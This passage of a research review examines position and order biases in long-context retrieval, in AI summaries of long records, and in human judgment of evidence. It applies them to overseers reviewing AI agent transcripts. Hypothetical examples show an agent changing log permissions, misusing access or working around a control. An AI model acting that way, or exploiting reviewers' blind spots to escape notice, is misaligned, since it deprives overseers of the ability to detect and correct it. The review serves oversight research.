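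These scores are strong evidence that retrieval has improved, even among near-identical distractors and in inputs far longer than those in the maths test. OpenAI gives one score for each range of lengths, not for each position, but a score of 100% rules out a weak position in that test. The longest range could still have one. If the targets were spread evenly and the whole shortfall came from the middle third, the score for that third would be about 89%.

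A model can retrieve facts well and still fail to connect them. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, descriptions of scientific papers and their references. One task was to say whether a chain of citations linked two of the papers. When the question involved 16 or 32 papers in a row, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". The input contained every fact they needed, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help.

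Tran and Saparov did not vary position, so this weakness is separate from middle neglect, but it can lead to the same mistake. An overseer might ask whether a permission change early in a run allowed a data leak much later. The model could find both events and still miss the steps that connect them. Most such investigations would involve shorter chains than the hardest ones in the test, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

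### What a test on agent transcripts would need

Agent transcripts are a hard case because the important event is often far from both ends. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 agent runs averaging 156 recorded steps, each with a reference label for the step where the root error occurred. In the median run, 48 steps followed that error, and in 28% of runs more than 100 did.

Existing studies suggest that models find errors less reliably in long inputs, but they don't show how much of this is due to position. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the standard methods identified the critical step in 35–50% of short runs and in fewer than 15% of long ones. Some of that drop is expected because a longer run has more steps to choose from. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compares positions and reports that GPT-4o detected errors less often in the middle of a long response than at either end. However, that version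 of GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the texts were single responses rather than records of an agent's actions.

A convincing test would insert the same consequential event, such as the log-permission change, at several points in real transcripts, including the beginning. The event would have to make equal sense at each point, perhaps by appearing in the output of one of several sub-agents working in parallel. The surrounding steps should include similar but harmless permission changes in one condition and unrelated work in another. Researchers would need both conditions to separate the effect of position from confusion between similar events.

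The transcripts would need to range from tens of thousands of tokens to a million, and the models should include the strongest available, with thinking on. Each model should answer a specific question, such as whether the agent changed who could see its logs, and a broad one, such as whether it did anything without authorisation. Researchers should try more than one prompt layout and report accuracy at every position.

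A test would need about 300 transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two positions, if moving the event changed the model's answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, in one transcript in ten. With 50 transcripts, it would reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more. If the strongest models stayed within a few points at every position, even when the event was among similar ones, overseers could stop worrying about middle neglect when they ask a model questions about a transcript. If accuracy fell only when the event was among similar ones, labelling those events more clearly would probably help more than moving them.

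## Whether AI summaries favour the beginning or end of their sources

To find out whether a summary favours the beginning or the end of a record, researchers first have to trace each sentence to the part of the record it came from, whereas they can mark a model's answer to a question right or wrong. Their results depend heavily on how they trace the sentences, which accounts for part of the disagreement between the inheritance view and the small-bias view.

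### Tracing a sentence to its source

The simplest method counts words shared by the summary and its source. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, took each pair of adjacent words (a bigram) in a summary, found every occurrence in the source, and noted which twentieth of the source each one fell in.

Suppose a summary includes the claim that an agent "gave other users access to its logs". The claim comes from the entry at turn 290, where the agent "changed the audit file's permissions so that anyone could read it", but the two passages share no bigrams. If an unrelated entry at turn 560 contains the phrase "access to its test data", the method attributes the claim to turn 560, and the summary seems to draw on the end of the run.

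Embeddings handle rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. However, it encodes each text separately, so it often pairs sentences that share a topic but differ in their facts. In an agent's log, it could easily match the summary to the wrong permission change.

Rahimi and colleagues compared every summary sentence with every sentence of its source using a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and scores how close they are in meaning. They ranked the scores, looked for the sharpest drop, and kept the source sentences above it that also scored well above the average.

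They then checked the three methods against professional annotators, who had picked out the source sentences behind 2,000 news summaries. Precision is the share of the sentences a method picked that the annotators had also picked.

| Method | XSum news articles | CNN/DailyMail news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bigrams | 50% | 59% |
| Embeddings (BERTScore) | 69% | 72% |
| Cross-encoder | 78% | 78% |

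Bigrams do badly on XSum because more than 80% of the bigrams in its summaries don't appear in the article. The cross-encoder is clearly the best of the three, but more than one in five of its choices are wrong. The check covered only news, and a log with hundreds of similar commands would probably be harder.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Researchers can mistake low coverage for low faithfulness if they measure faithfulness carelessly. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a five-sentence summary of five unrelated documents, with each sentence faithful to a different document. The summary contains no errors, but checking all of it against any one of the documents gives a score of 20%, because that document supports only one of the five sentences.

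Wan and colleagues avoid this by checking each sentence against each document and keeping only its best score. In the example, every sentence then scores 100%. The method cannot detect omissions, though, so an overseer worried about a missing log-permission change needs a measure of coverage.

*Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) measures position bias by comparing where in an article a model's summary and a human-written summary get their content. By this definition, a model that draws heavily on the opening has a position bias only if the human summary draws on it less.

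Models that judge summaries can also be biased by order. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge faithfulness, its agreement with human labels changed by up to 7.8 percentage points with the order of the source documents. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a similar problem when newer models compare summaries. Four models chose the better of two summaries, then chose again with the two swapped. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, about the rate expected from random choice. An organisation that uses a model to grade its incident summaries should run each comparison in both orders.

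### The early evidence for a lean towards the ends

Ravaut and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, on ten collections of news, dialogue, scientific papers, government reports and other texts. In eight of the ten, summaries written by people drew more on the beginning of the source than on the rest. The models' summaries favoured the beginning even more strongly, and took far more of their bigrams from the first fifth of the source.

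Some of these models could not read a whole long document, which would by itself favour the opening. The researchers therefore reanalysed only the part that fitted into the model's input, this time matching whole sentences by their shared words. The first and last tenths of the input were heavily over-represented in the summaries, with a clear U-shape for medical papers and television scripts. Where the software had cut the document short, the last tenth was just the text before the cut. This result is hard to explain as good judgment, because nothing about the document's structure makes that text important.

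In two further experiments, the researchers placed one relevant document at different positions among unrelated ones, labelled it as relevant, and asked for a summary of that document alone. The summaries were noticeably worse when it was neither first nor last. XGen-7B and Mistral-7B did better with it at the beginning, Flan-UL2 did better with it at the end, and the Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5 did better with it at either end. But because the researchers had labelled the relevant document, the task was closer to answering a question than to deciding what matters in a record.

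The other experiment does not clearly support Ravaut and colleagues' conclusion that models largely ignore the middle. They kept the first and last documents and replaced those in between with unrelated text. On one set of scientific abstracts, Llama-2-13B kept 98% of its usual performance, but it also kept 98% when the middle documents were removed, which suggests that those documents added little to begin with. On news articles, Llama-2-7B kept 91% of its performance when the middle documents were removed and 78% when they were replaced, a 13-point difference that would not have appeared if the model had ignored them.

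### Faithfulness to the middle, and the swing on SummHay

Wan and colleagues asked whether models also make more mistakes about the middle. They used six datasets:

- MultiNews, with several news articles on one event
- MultiXScience, with abstracts of related scientific papers
- ArXiv and PubMed, with single papers divided into sections
- DiverseSumm, with ten news articles that differ or conflict
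- SummHay, with 100 documents per input

The inputs from the first four contained five documents or sections. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and four open models wrote the summaries, except for SummHay, where the researchers reused existing summaries from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

On MultiNews, ArXiv and PubMed, faithfulness followed a U-shaped curve, with more unsupported statements about the middle of the source than about either end. On MultiXScience, faithfulness was highest for the beginning. On DiverseSumm, it did not dip in the middle, perhaps because the models were explicitly prompted to combine the articles.

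The curve alone cannot separate position from content, since the middle sections of a paper may be harder to summarise. The researchers therefore sorted the documents by their similarity to a human-written summary and put the most important ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. These are the faithfulness scores out of 100:

| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last | Largest difference |
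|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 77.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 5.4 |
| PubMed | 80.6 | 83.5 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| MultiNews | 83.5 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 2.5 |
| MultiXScience | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 2.1 |
| SummHay | 66.4 | 68.7 | 85.5 | 19.1 |

MultiNews and MultiXScience give the clearest comparison for short inputs, because their documents have no natural order that sorting could disrupt. In both, results were worst when the key content was in the middle, but only by 2 to 3 points. On PubMed, results were best when it was in the middle, although reordering a paper's sections also breaks up its argument.

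The 19.1-point swing on SummHay is much larger and follows a different pattern. Summaries were far more faithful when the important documents came last, and slightly less faithful when they came first than when they came in the middle. Wan and colleagues think the length of the input caused this recency effect. When they added documents one at a time in other datasets, faithfulness usually fell at first and then recovered, as if the models had switched to the latest material. They did not run that test on SummHay because of the cost, and they also used different models on SummHay than on the other datasets. SummHay is still the dataset most like a long agent run, and a recency effect would make a summary less reliable when the important events came early.

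Wan and colleagues computed these scores with a crude tool, a small model called MiniCheck that averaged 61% accuracy against human labels, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Because MiniCheck examined each document separately, its errors should not depend on where a document stood in the input. They mostly add noise, which makes a 2-point swing much less reliable but has little effect on a 19-point one.

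### Two attempts at a single score

Alessa and colleagues reduced the problem to one number. They divide each source into thirds and measure the embedding similarity between the summary and each third. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that resemble the first third more than the middle third by over 0.05:

primacy score = (number of summaries where *b* > *m* + 0.05) ÷ (number of summaries)

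Here *b* is the similarity to the beginning and *m* the similarity to the middle. Four invented summaries show how it works:

| Summary | *b* | *m* | *b* − *m* | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 | No |
| C | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.01 | No |
| D | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.06 | No |

One in four summaries counts, so the score is 25%. In the actual study, four models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The eight scores ranged from 4.0% to 7.6% and averaged 5.94%.

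The primacy score subtracts nothing for summary D, even though D tilts towards the middle almost as much as A tilts towards the beginning. A model with no bias would therefore still get a positive score, because some of its summaries would land above the threshold by chance. This seems to have happened with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its summaries of news interviews had an average similarity of 0.828 to the beginning and 0.827 to the middle, yet its primacy score was 4.9%. A fairer score would subtract the share of summaries that tilt the other way.

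The averages are better evidence. For all four models and both kinds of text, summaries resembled the first third of the source most, though usually by only 0.01 to 0.02. There were no human summaries for comparison, so this could still be because reviewers and interviewers tend to open with the main point.

Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, looked for what a summary leaves out. They collected 2,773 English and French conversations, from short chats to council meetings of 10,000 words. They used embeddings to find the sentences with the weakest match to anything in the summary, and counted these as skipped. A summary had a leading bias if the skipped sentences lay mainly towards the end of the conversation, and a recency bias if they lay mainly towards the beginning.

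For short English conversations, averaging about 670 tokens, the ten open models favoured the beginning in 37–47% of summaries and the end in 23–32%, with the rest neutral. GPT-4o favoured the beginning in 61% and the end in 29%. In French, where almost all the conversations were short calls to a transport company, most models slightly favoured the end. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because calls usually reach a resolution near the end, which would make the preference reasonable.

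They also report that bias was strong in short conversations and almost vanished in long ones, with its average size falling from about 1.4 to 0.03. Their control tests, which used artificial summaries made by copying sentences from a known part of each conversation, cast doubt on that comparison. In short conversations, sentences copied at random from the middle scored higher for bias (about 1.9) than sentences copied from the opening (about 1.5). In long conversations, extracts from the opening scored only about a tenth as high as in short ones, although they were just as one-sided.

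The direction of the bias is more trustworthy, because the method correctly classified most extracts from either end. By this measure, the models did not consistently favour either end of long conversations. Sun and colleagues warn that summaries of long conversations may cover too little for a preference to show. The method also cannot detect neglect of the middle, because a summary that used both ends equally and skipped everything between them would be scored as balanced.

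### How much document structure explains

To test their view that most of these patterns are sensible responses to how people write, Rahimi and colleagues ran five models (GPT-3.5, Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5-7B) on six datasets and used the cross-encoder to find where each summary drew its content. On a scale where 0 is the start of the document and 1 is the end, these were the average positions:

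| Dataset | People's summaries | Models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.32 | 0.36–0.42 |
| XSum (news) | 0.31 | 0.35–0.40 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 0.40 | 0.43–0.45 |

People and models both favoured the opening, but the models did so less. Ravaut and colleagues had found that models favoured it more than people did, on these same three datasets among others. Bigram matching is known to understate the use of openings, but this alone does not explain their result, because it should have hidden the models' preference. The likelier explanation is that the error affected people's summaries more. If people reworded their sources more than the models did, bigram matching would often have missed the passages they used and scattered the matches across the document, making people seem to draw on it more evenly than they did.

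The other three datasets have longer inputs, and the results depended on the kind of document. On government reports, GPT-3.5 drew on different parts of the source in almost the same proportions as people did. On scientific papers, its proportions differed markedly from people's, and Mistral-7B took 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for people. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as adaptation to different kinds of document. That explains the cases where models match people. It doesn't explain the results on scientific papers, because people summarised the same papers and drew on the sections in different proportions.

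The third long dataset, Multi-News, joins several articles on the same event. Four of the five models spread their content over the input almost exactly as people did, with the two distributions never more than 3 percentage points apart. For Mistral-7B the gap was 22 points, and it leaned much more towards the beginning. Rahimi and colleagues say the Multi-News results refute the idea that models neglect the middle of their input, partly because the median position of the content was close to 0.5 for most models. The similarity to people is better evidence, because a model that took half its content from the very beginning and half from the very end could also have a median near 0.5.

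*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) provides evidence against the structural explanation. Models had to extract the passages that supported their summaries, which are easier to trace because they mostly keep the source's wording. All the models without special training took too few passages from the middle. The human-written summaries drew evenly on the whole source in every dataset but one, where they favoured the end, so the structure of the documents does not explain why the models used too little of the middle.

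### What happens when separate documents change places

Reordering separate documents is the most direct test, because each document keeps its own structure and only its place changes. Rahimi and colleagues swapped the order of two joined documents in 500 examples from each of the three shorter datasets. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, summaries reliably used more sentences from a document when it came second. In two, both with Llama-3.2-1B, they reliably used more when it came first. The remaining two showed no reliable effect of order.

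The largest change was only 0.84 sentences, but the changes look bigger as proportions. On chat conversations, Mistral-7B used 2.43 sentences of a document when it came first and 3.02 when it came second, an increase of almost a quarter. No feature of the documents can justify this increase, because the same document was used in both positions.

By contrast, only 3 of 30 comparisons found a reliable difference in which parts of a document the models drew on, and one or two would be expected by chance. The models seem to select material within a document by its content, but the space they give each document depends partly on order. If a log lists the work of two sub-agents one after the other, the order might therefore change how much of the summary each one receives without changing which of its actions stand out. The experiment used only two documents, so it could not test whether models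 neglect documents in the middle.

In Ma's experiment with news articles on abortion, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three articles in all six possible orders. For all three stances, the summaries were closer in meaning to an article when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Position accounted for 4–7% of the variation in the scores. Second and third place did not differ reliably, which suggests primacy rather than neglect of the middle. There was no reliable effect on a measure of shared words.

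Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no significant effect of order in a larger test. Thirteen open models summarised the coverage of 181 news events, with the articles in random order or with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first. Their measures could have missed what Ma found. One measure is the gap between the most and the least represented political leaning in a summary. This gap would be the same if a summary tilted left with a left-leaning article first and equally far right with a right-leaning article first. Likewise, the average similarity between a summary and all the articles does not change if the summary becomes more similar to one article and equally less similar to another. The result suggests that order has little effect on the overall quality of the summaries, but it is weaker evidence about which side an early article helps.

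The direction of the effect therefore varies. Summaries usually favoured the later document in Rahimi's tests and on SummHay, but the first one in Ma's. The studies used different models, input lengths and measures. Ma measured resemblance, for example, while Rahimi and colleagues counted sentences. An overseer who knows only that a model wrote the summary can't tell which end of the record it is likely to favour.

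### Newer models

Most of the summarisers in these studies are old or small. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, is the most recent, and many of the others have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Since small models had the most position bias in Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, the older results may well overstate the position bias of a current flagship model.

The closest test of newer summarisers uses video. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two or four short videos and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the order so that every video appeared once in every position. They measured coverage, the share of a human-written description that the summary included.

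Their measure of direction for two videos is the coverage of the second minus the coverage of the first, divided by the sum of the two. Summaries that covered 46% of the description for the first video and 34% for the second would score −15%. On short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 scored about −15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about +18%. GPT-5.4's summaries of the second video tended to be generic, for instance mentioning a pit stop and loose tyres without saying that anyone was changing them.

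With four videos, these large effects mostly disappeared. GPT-5.4's scores stayed within about 3% of zero, favouring earlier videos on some material and later videos on other material. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured later videos in all six settings, by 1% to 7%. For both models, coverage of the middle two videos was within about 2 percentage points of coverage of the outer two, so there was little sign that they neglected the middle. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so the individual large scores are uncertain. The task was also forgiving because it guaranteed every video its own summary, whereas a model summarising an incident log can leave an entry out entirely.

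Newer models can still be very sensitive to order when they have to weigh many items together. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models inputs containing many separate items and varied where the items with the majority label appeared. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by at least 40 percentage points for every model, and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers chose the arrangements to expose this weakness. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7, seldom gave a valid answer because they often ran out of space.

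These were not summaries, but summaries often contain the same kind of judgment. If a model writes that most entries in an incident record point to misuse, it has weighed many entries at once. Their order could affect that judgment even when the summary mentions every important entry.

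## How order changes the way people judge evidence

People can also reach different conclusions when the same items are presented in a different order. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of traits describing an imaginary person. Some heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and others heard the same words in reverse. Those who heard the good traits first formed a better impression of the person. This is a primacy effect, and *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites later experiments with the same result.

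Several of Asch's trait words are ambiguous. "Critical" can mean discerning or merely fault-finding, and people who hear "intelligent" first tend to choose the kinder reading. Summaries of agent runs contain similarly ambiguous language. When reviewers read that an agent "worked around" a permission error, those who have just read about its careful testing may think it resourceful, while those who have just read about a deleted file may suspect it of evading a control.

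With legal evidence, however, later material usually has more influence. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) cites eleven studies that found recency effects, one that found primacy effects and one that found both. These citations are not a systematic count, but a theory of order effects has to allow for both directions.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn tried to explain both with one rule. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief, which serves as an anchor, and moves it with each new item:

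new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

In symbols, this is *S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*], where *S* is the belief, *x*ₖ is the *k*th item, *s*(*x*ₖ) is its value, *w*ₖ is its weight and *R* is the reference point. Belief runs from 0 to 1 and might be an overseer's estimate of the probability that an agent misused its access. If the overseer asks whether each item supports or undermines that claim, the item's value runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the reference point is 0.

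The weight is what makes order matter, because it depends on the belief the person already holds:

- for an item against the claim, weight = α × old belief
- for an item in favour of it, weight = β × (1 − old belief)

Here α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, each between 0 and 1. The same piece of negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while positive evidence raises a strong belief less. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

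Suppose an overseer starts with a belief of 0.5, has full sensitivity (α = β = 1), and reads one item worth +0.4 and one worth −0.4. If the positive item comes first, belief rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.7. The negative item then has a weight of 0.7, so it lowers belief by 0.28.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
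| Negative, then positive | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

After seeing two equally strong but opposing items, the overseer ends up on the side of the later one, which is a recency effect. The final belief differs by 0.16 between the two orders. Algebra shows that this gap always equals α × β × the strengths of the two items (here 1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4), whatever the starting belief. Order effects should therefore be larger when the conflicting items are stronger. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern, with more recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

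When all the items point the same way, the equations give the same final belief in any order. Two positive items, for example, each remove a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, and those shares can be applied in either order. So if every entry in an incident record is alarming, the model predicts no order effect for an overseer who treats each entry as evidence for or against misuse.

Consecutive items that favor the same side act like a single stronger item. Suppose a record has four items worth +0.2 and four worth −0.2. If the two kinds alternate, the final belief is 0.45 or 0.55, depending on which kind comes last. If all four of one kind come before all four of the other, the final belief is 0.33 or 0.67. An incident record that lists one sub-agent's suspicious acts and then another's innocent explanations should therefore produce a much larger order effect than one that mixes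 them.

Hogarth and Einhorn also covered tasks in which people estimate a quantity. If each log entry carries a risk score from 0 to 1 and the overseer keeps a running overall score, the overseer compares each new score with the current overall score, not with 0. Starting from 0.5, scores of 0.6 and then 0.9 lead to 0.71, while 0.9 and then 0.6 lead to 0.63. Recency appears even though both scores are above the starting point, because a 0.6 that comes after the 0.9 is below the overall score by then and lowers it.

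### Short and long series

In end-of-sequence judgment, the model has belief move only once:

final belief = starting belief + weight × (combined value of all the items − reference point)

This equation alone gives no extra weight to early or late items. If the combined value of +0.4 and −0.4 is their sum, belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Primacy arises only if early items count for more in the combined value or set the starting point, which Hogarth and Einhorn expected in simple tasks. In complex tasks, they expected people to update item by item, which produces recency.

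They predicted separately that, over a long series, people tire and become less sensitive to new items, so α and β fall and the early items keep their influence.

| Series | Task | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to about 12 items) | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long (about 17 items or more) | Simple or complex | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

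A 580-turn transcript is a very long series, while a ten-sentence summary is a short one. If the model is right, an overseer who reads the whole transcript is prone to primacy, and one who rates the summary sentence by sentence is prone to recency. Replacing the transcript with the summary could therefore reverse the overseer's bias, even if the summary were balanced.

### Jurors as storytellers

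In the belief-adjustment model, each item of evidence separately moves a person's belief up or down. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who studied how jurors reason, thought that people instead arrange the evidence into a story. In their story model, a juror builds one or more accounts of what happened, linking events by cause and motive, and then picks the verdict that best matches the most convincing account. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, say a story is convincing when it accounts for most of the evidence, is coherent, and fits better than any rival story.

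On this theory, it should matter little whether the prosecution or the defence goes last, because jurors rearrange the events for themselves. The order of presentation can still make that easier or harder. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Pennington and Hastie found evidence more persuasive when it was presented in the order of the story than in a random order. Qiao and Lagnado point out that this is different from one side gaining an advantage by speaking last.

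In agent records, how the evidence is grouped may matter more than whether it comes first or last. Suppose the log shows an agent finding a restricted folder, changing its permissions and copying a file in three consecutive entries, while the innocent explanation is spread over a configuration note at turn 12, an operator's message at turn 200 and an error report at turn 430. The reviewer can read the suspicious story in one place but has to piece together the innocent one. This problem doesn't depend on which evidence is nearer the start or the end, so an experiment that only reversed the log would miss it.

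### A theft case in three orders

Engel and colleagues tested the effect of order with a fictional theft from a company safe. Few people knew the access code, a witness was confident of having seen one employee at the scene, and a car of the same uncommon type as his had been there. In his favour, someone saw him shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. Participants acted as jurors, read each of the dozen pieces of information once on a screen and could not go back.

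In the first study, 221 people read either the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture of incriminating and exonerating evidence. Those who gave an opinion only at the end estimated the probability of guilt at 52% on average when the incriminating evidence came first and 64% when the evidence was mixed. Convictions were also less common when the incriminating evidence came first, but that difference could have been due to chance. A second study, with 332 people, added a group that read the exonerating evidence first. The average estimates were 54% with the incriminating evidence first, 65% with a mixture and 69% with the exonerating evidence first. This time, convictions also differed reliably between the incriminating-first and exonerating-first groups.

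Roughly half the participants in both studies also had to say halfway through which verdict they leaned towards. Engel and colleagues expected this to strengthen any primacy, because people might defend a position they had already taken. These are the results for that half of the second study, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

| Order | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimated probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
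|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Balanced | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict at the halfway point was the least inclined at the end. Engel and colleagues interpret this as people correcting for their biased first impression. That interpretation is too favorable, because a successful correction would have brought the three groups together, and they ended up in the opposite order. An overseer who changed their mind this much would be no less biased than one who kept their first impression.

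Engel and colleagues built the case so that a correct calculation put the probability of guilt above 99.9%. All three groups gave estimates far below that. The group that read the incriminating evidence last came closest, ahead of the group that read the balanced order. An order effect shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which one, and an average over several orders can also be wrong.

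Engel and colleagues also checked whether people reinterpreted the evidence to fit their verdict. Before the case, participants rated similar clues in everyday settings, such as whether a witness's confident identification made it likely that a particular person had brought flowers for a colleague. After the verdict, they rated the clues from the case. Their ratings shifted towards their own verdict by 4–5% of the scale. This shift was modest and its size did not depend on the order of the evidence, so it does little to explain the recency effect. It is still a reason for caution when reviewers describe, after deciding, which findings were strong.

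### Judging piece by piece or all at once

The theft case fits Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of recency in complex tasks, but Qiao and Lagnado's results don't. Their case, loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was overturned in 2003, had four items of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Half of the 159 people in their first study answered questions after every item. The others, the end-of-sequence group, answered after reading all of one side's evidence and again after reading the other side's.

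In the step-by-step group, the final probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Verdicts also differed with the order. In the other group, the order made no reliable difference to either. In a second study, 93 people judged one side's evidence item by item and then the other side's as a whole, and again the order made no reliable difference. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on people taking in the latest evidence piece by piece.

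Their results do not rule out a smaller recency effect when people judge evidence as a whole. In the second study, the averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency. The top of that range matches the 15-point gap between Engel and colleagues' two one-sided orders, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

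If the difference is real, the way the evidence was displayed is a likely cause. Engel and colleagues asked for a verdict only at the end, but they showed the evidence in isolated pieces that people could not revisit. Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group read each side's evidence as a set. A reviewer with a six-sentence summary on the screen is closer to that group, while one who scrolls through a live feed of an agent's actions is closer to Engel and colleagues' jurors, even if the reviewer gives no rating until the end.

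Qiao and Lagnado also compared people's ratings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The rule multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of each item of evidence. An item three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent triples the odds, and the reverse divides them by three. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so someone who follows the rule and gives each item the same strength in both orders cannot show an order effect.

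To apply the rule, the researchers asked participants how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. The step-by-step group's ratings stayed close to the rule at every stage but still showed strong recency. Either the order changed how strong people thought the items were, or small departures from the rule added up over eight items. Someone who checks an overseer's reasoning one step at a time could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the final rating depends on the order.

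The end-of-sequence group departed from the rule when the defence came last. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own answers implied 63%. The gap was similar in the second study, where the figures were 55% and 70%. So people who judge a body of evidence as a whole may be less sensitive to order without being more accurate.

### The effect of giving an early opinion

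If judging evidence step by step causes recency, giving just one opinion partway through might cause some too. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested this with summaries of real criminal cases from Polish courts. Each summary had one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. For some cases, participants rated the suspect's guilt after each part, and for others only at the end. The second part influenced their final rating more when they had already rated the first.

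White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, found the same effect in an opinion survey of 868 people at 84 organisations, where rating one thing made people's opinion of the next, contrasting thing more extreme. A model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but not its physics, originally predicted the effect. In that model, answering a question commits a person to the answer, so contrary evidence then moves them further than it would if they were still unsure. White and colleagues show that the belief-adjustment model can also broadly account for the effect.

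Engel and colleagues found no such effect when they asked participants for a leaning, and they advise legal systems not to worry about provisional opinions. But their evidence for this is weak. They estimate that stating a leaning reduced the gap between the two one-sided orders by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so stating a leaning could have almost removed the recency effect or made it much stronger.

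Early opinions can also have the reverse effect. In a 1969 experiment that Engel and colleagues describe, mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case and showed clear primacy. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes another in which students' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. A public or considered verdict may commit people to their first view more than a number on a scale does, though none of these studies compared the two directly. Many review tools ask for a provisional risk score before the reviewer has finished reading. That score probably affects the reviewer's judgment, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

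### Judges, doctors and auditors

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, whereas overseers often have years of training. Wojciechowski and colleagues' participants included 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, as well as 40 people with no legal background. They rated each suspect's guilt from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. All four groups gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last:

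| Group | Participants | Shift towards the later part |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 | 0.14 |
| Prosecutors | 18 | 0.12 |
| Attorneys | 22 | 0.08 |
| People with no legal background | 40 | 0.21 |

For a judge, this amounts to more than one point on the original ten-point scale. Wojciechowski and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups and conclude that there is no evidence that professionals are less biased. But all three professional groups had smaller shifts than the lay group, with an average of 0.12 when weighted by group size. The study included few professionals, and the statistical test still came close to the usual threshold. These results suggest that legal experience does not remove recency but may well reduce it.

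The study is unusually relevant to overseers because its participants read short summaries of longer files. They had the summaries on paper, mostly at home, and could turn back to the first part, so the recency effect did not depend on the earlier evidence being out of reach. In this setting the researchers could not check whether people read the parts in the right order, but they found the same effect among psychology students under supervision. The professionals came from the first author's own network and may not be typical of judges or lawyers.

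Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a case in which the prosecution and the defence each proposed a sentence. Both proposals influenced the students' own sentences, but it made no difference which came first. The sample is large enough to take this result seriously, but the students were weighing two numbers, each an obvious bid by one side, rather than deciding what had happened. The result is therefore most relevant to an overseer who sees two competing risk scores, perhaps from two monitoring models.

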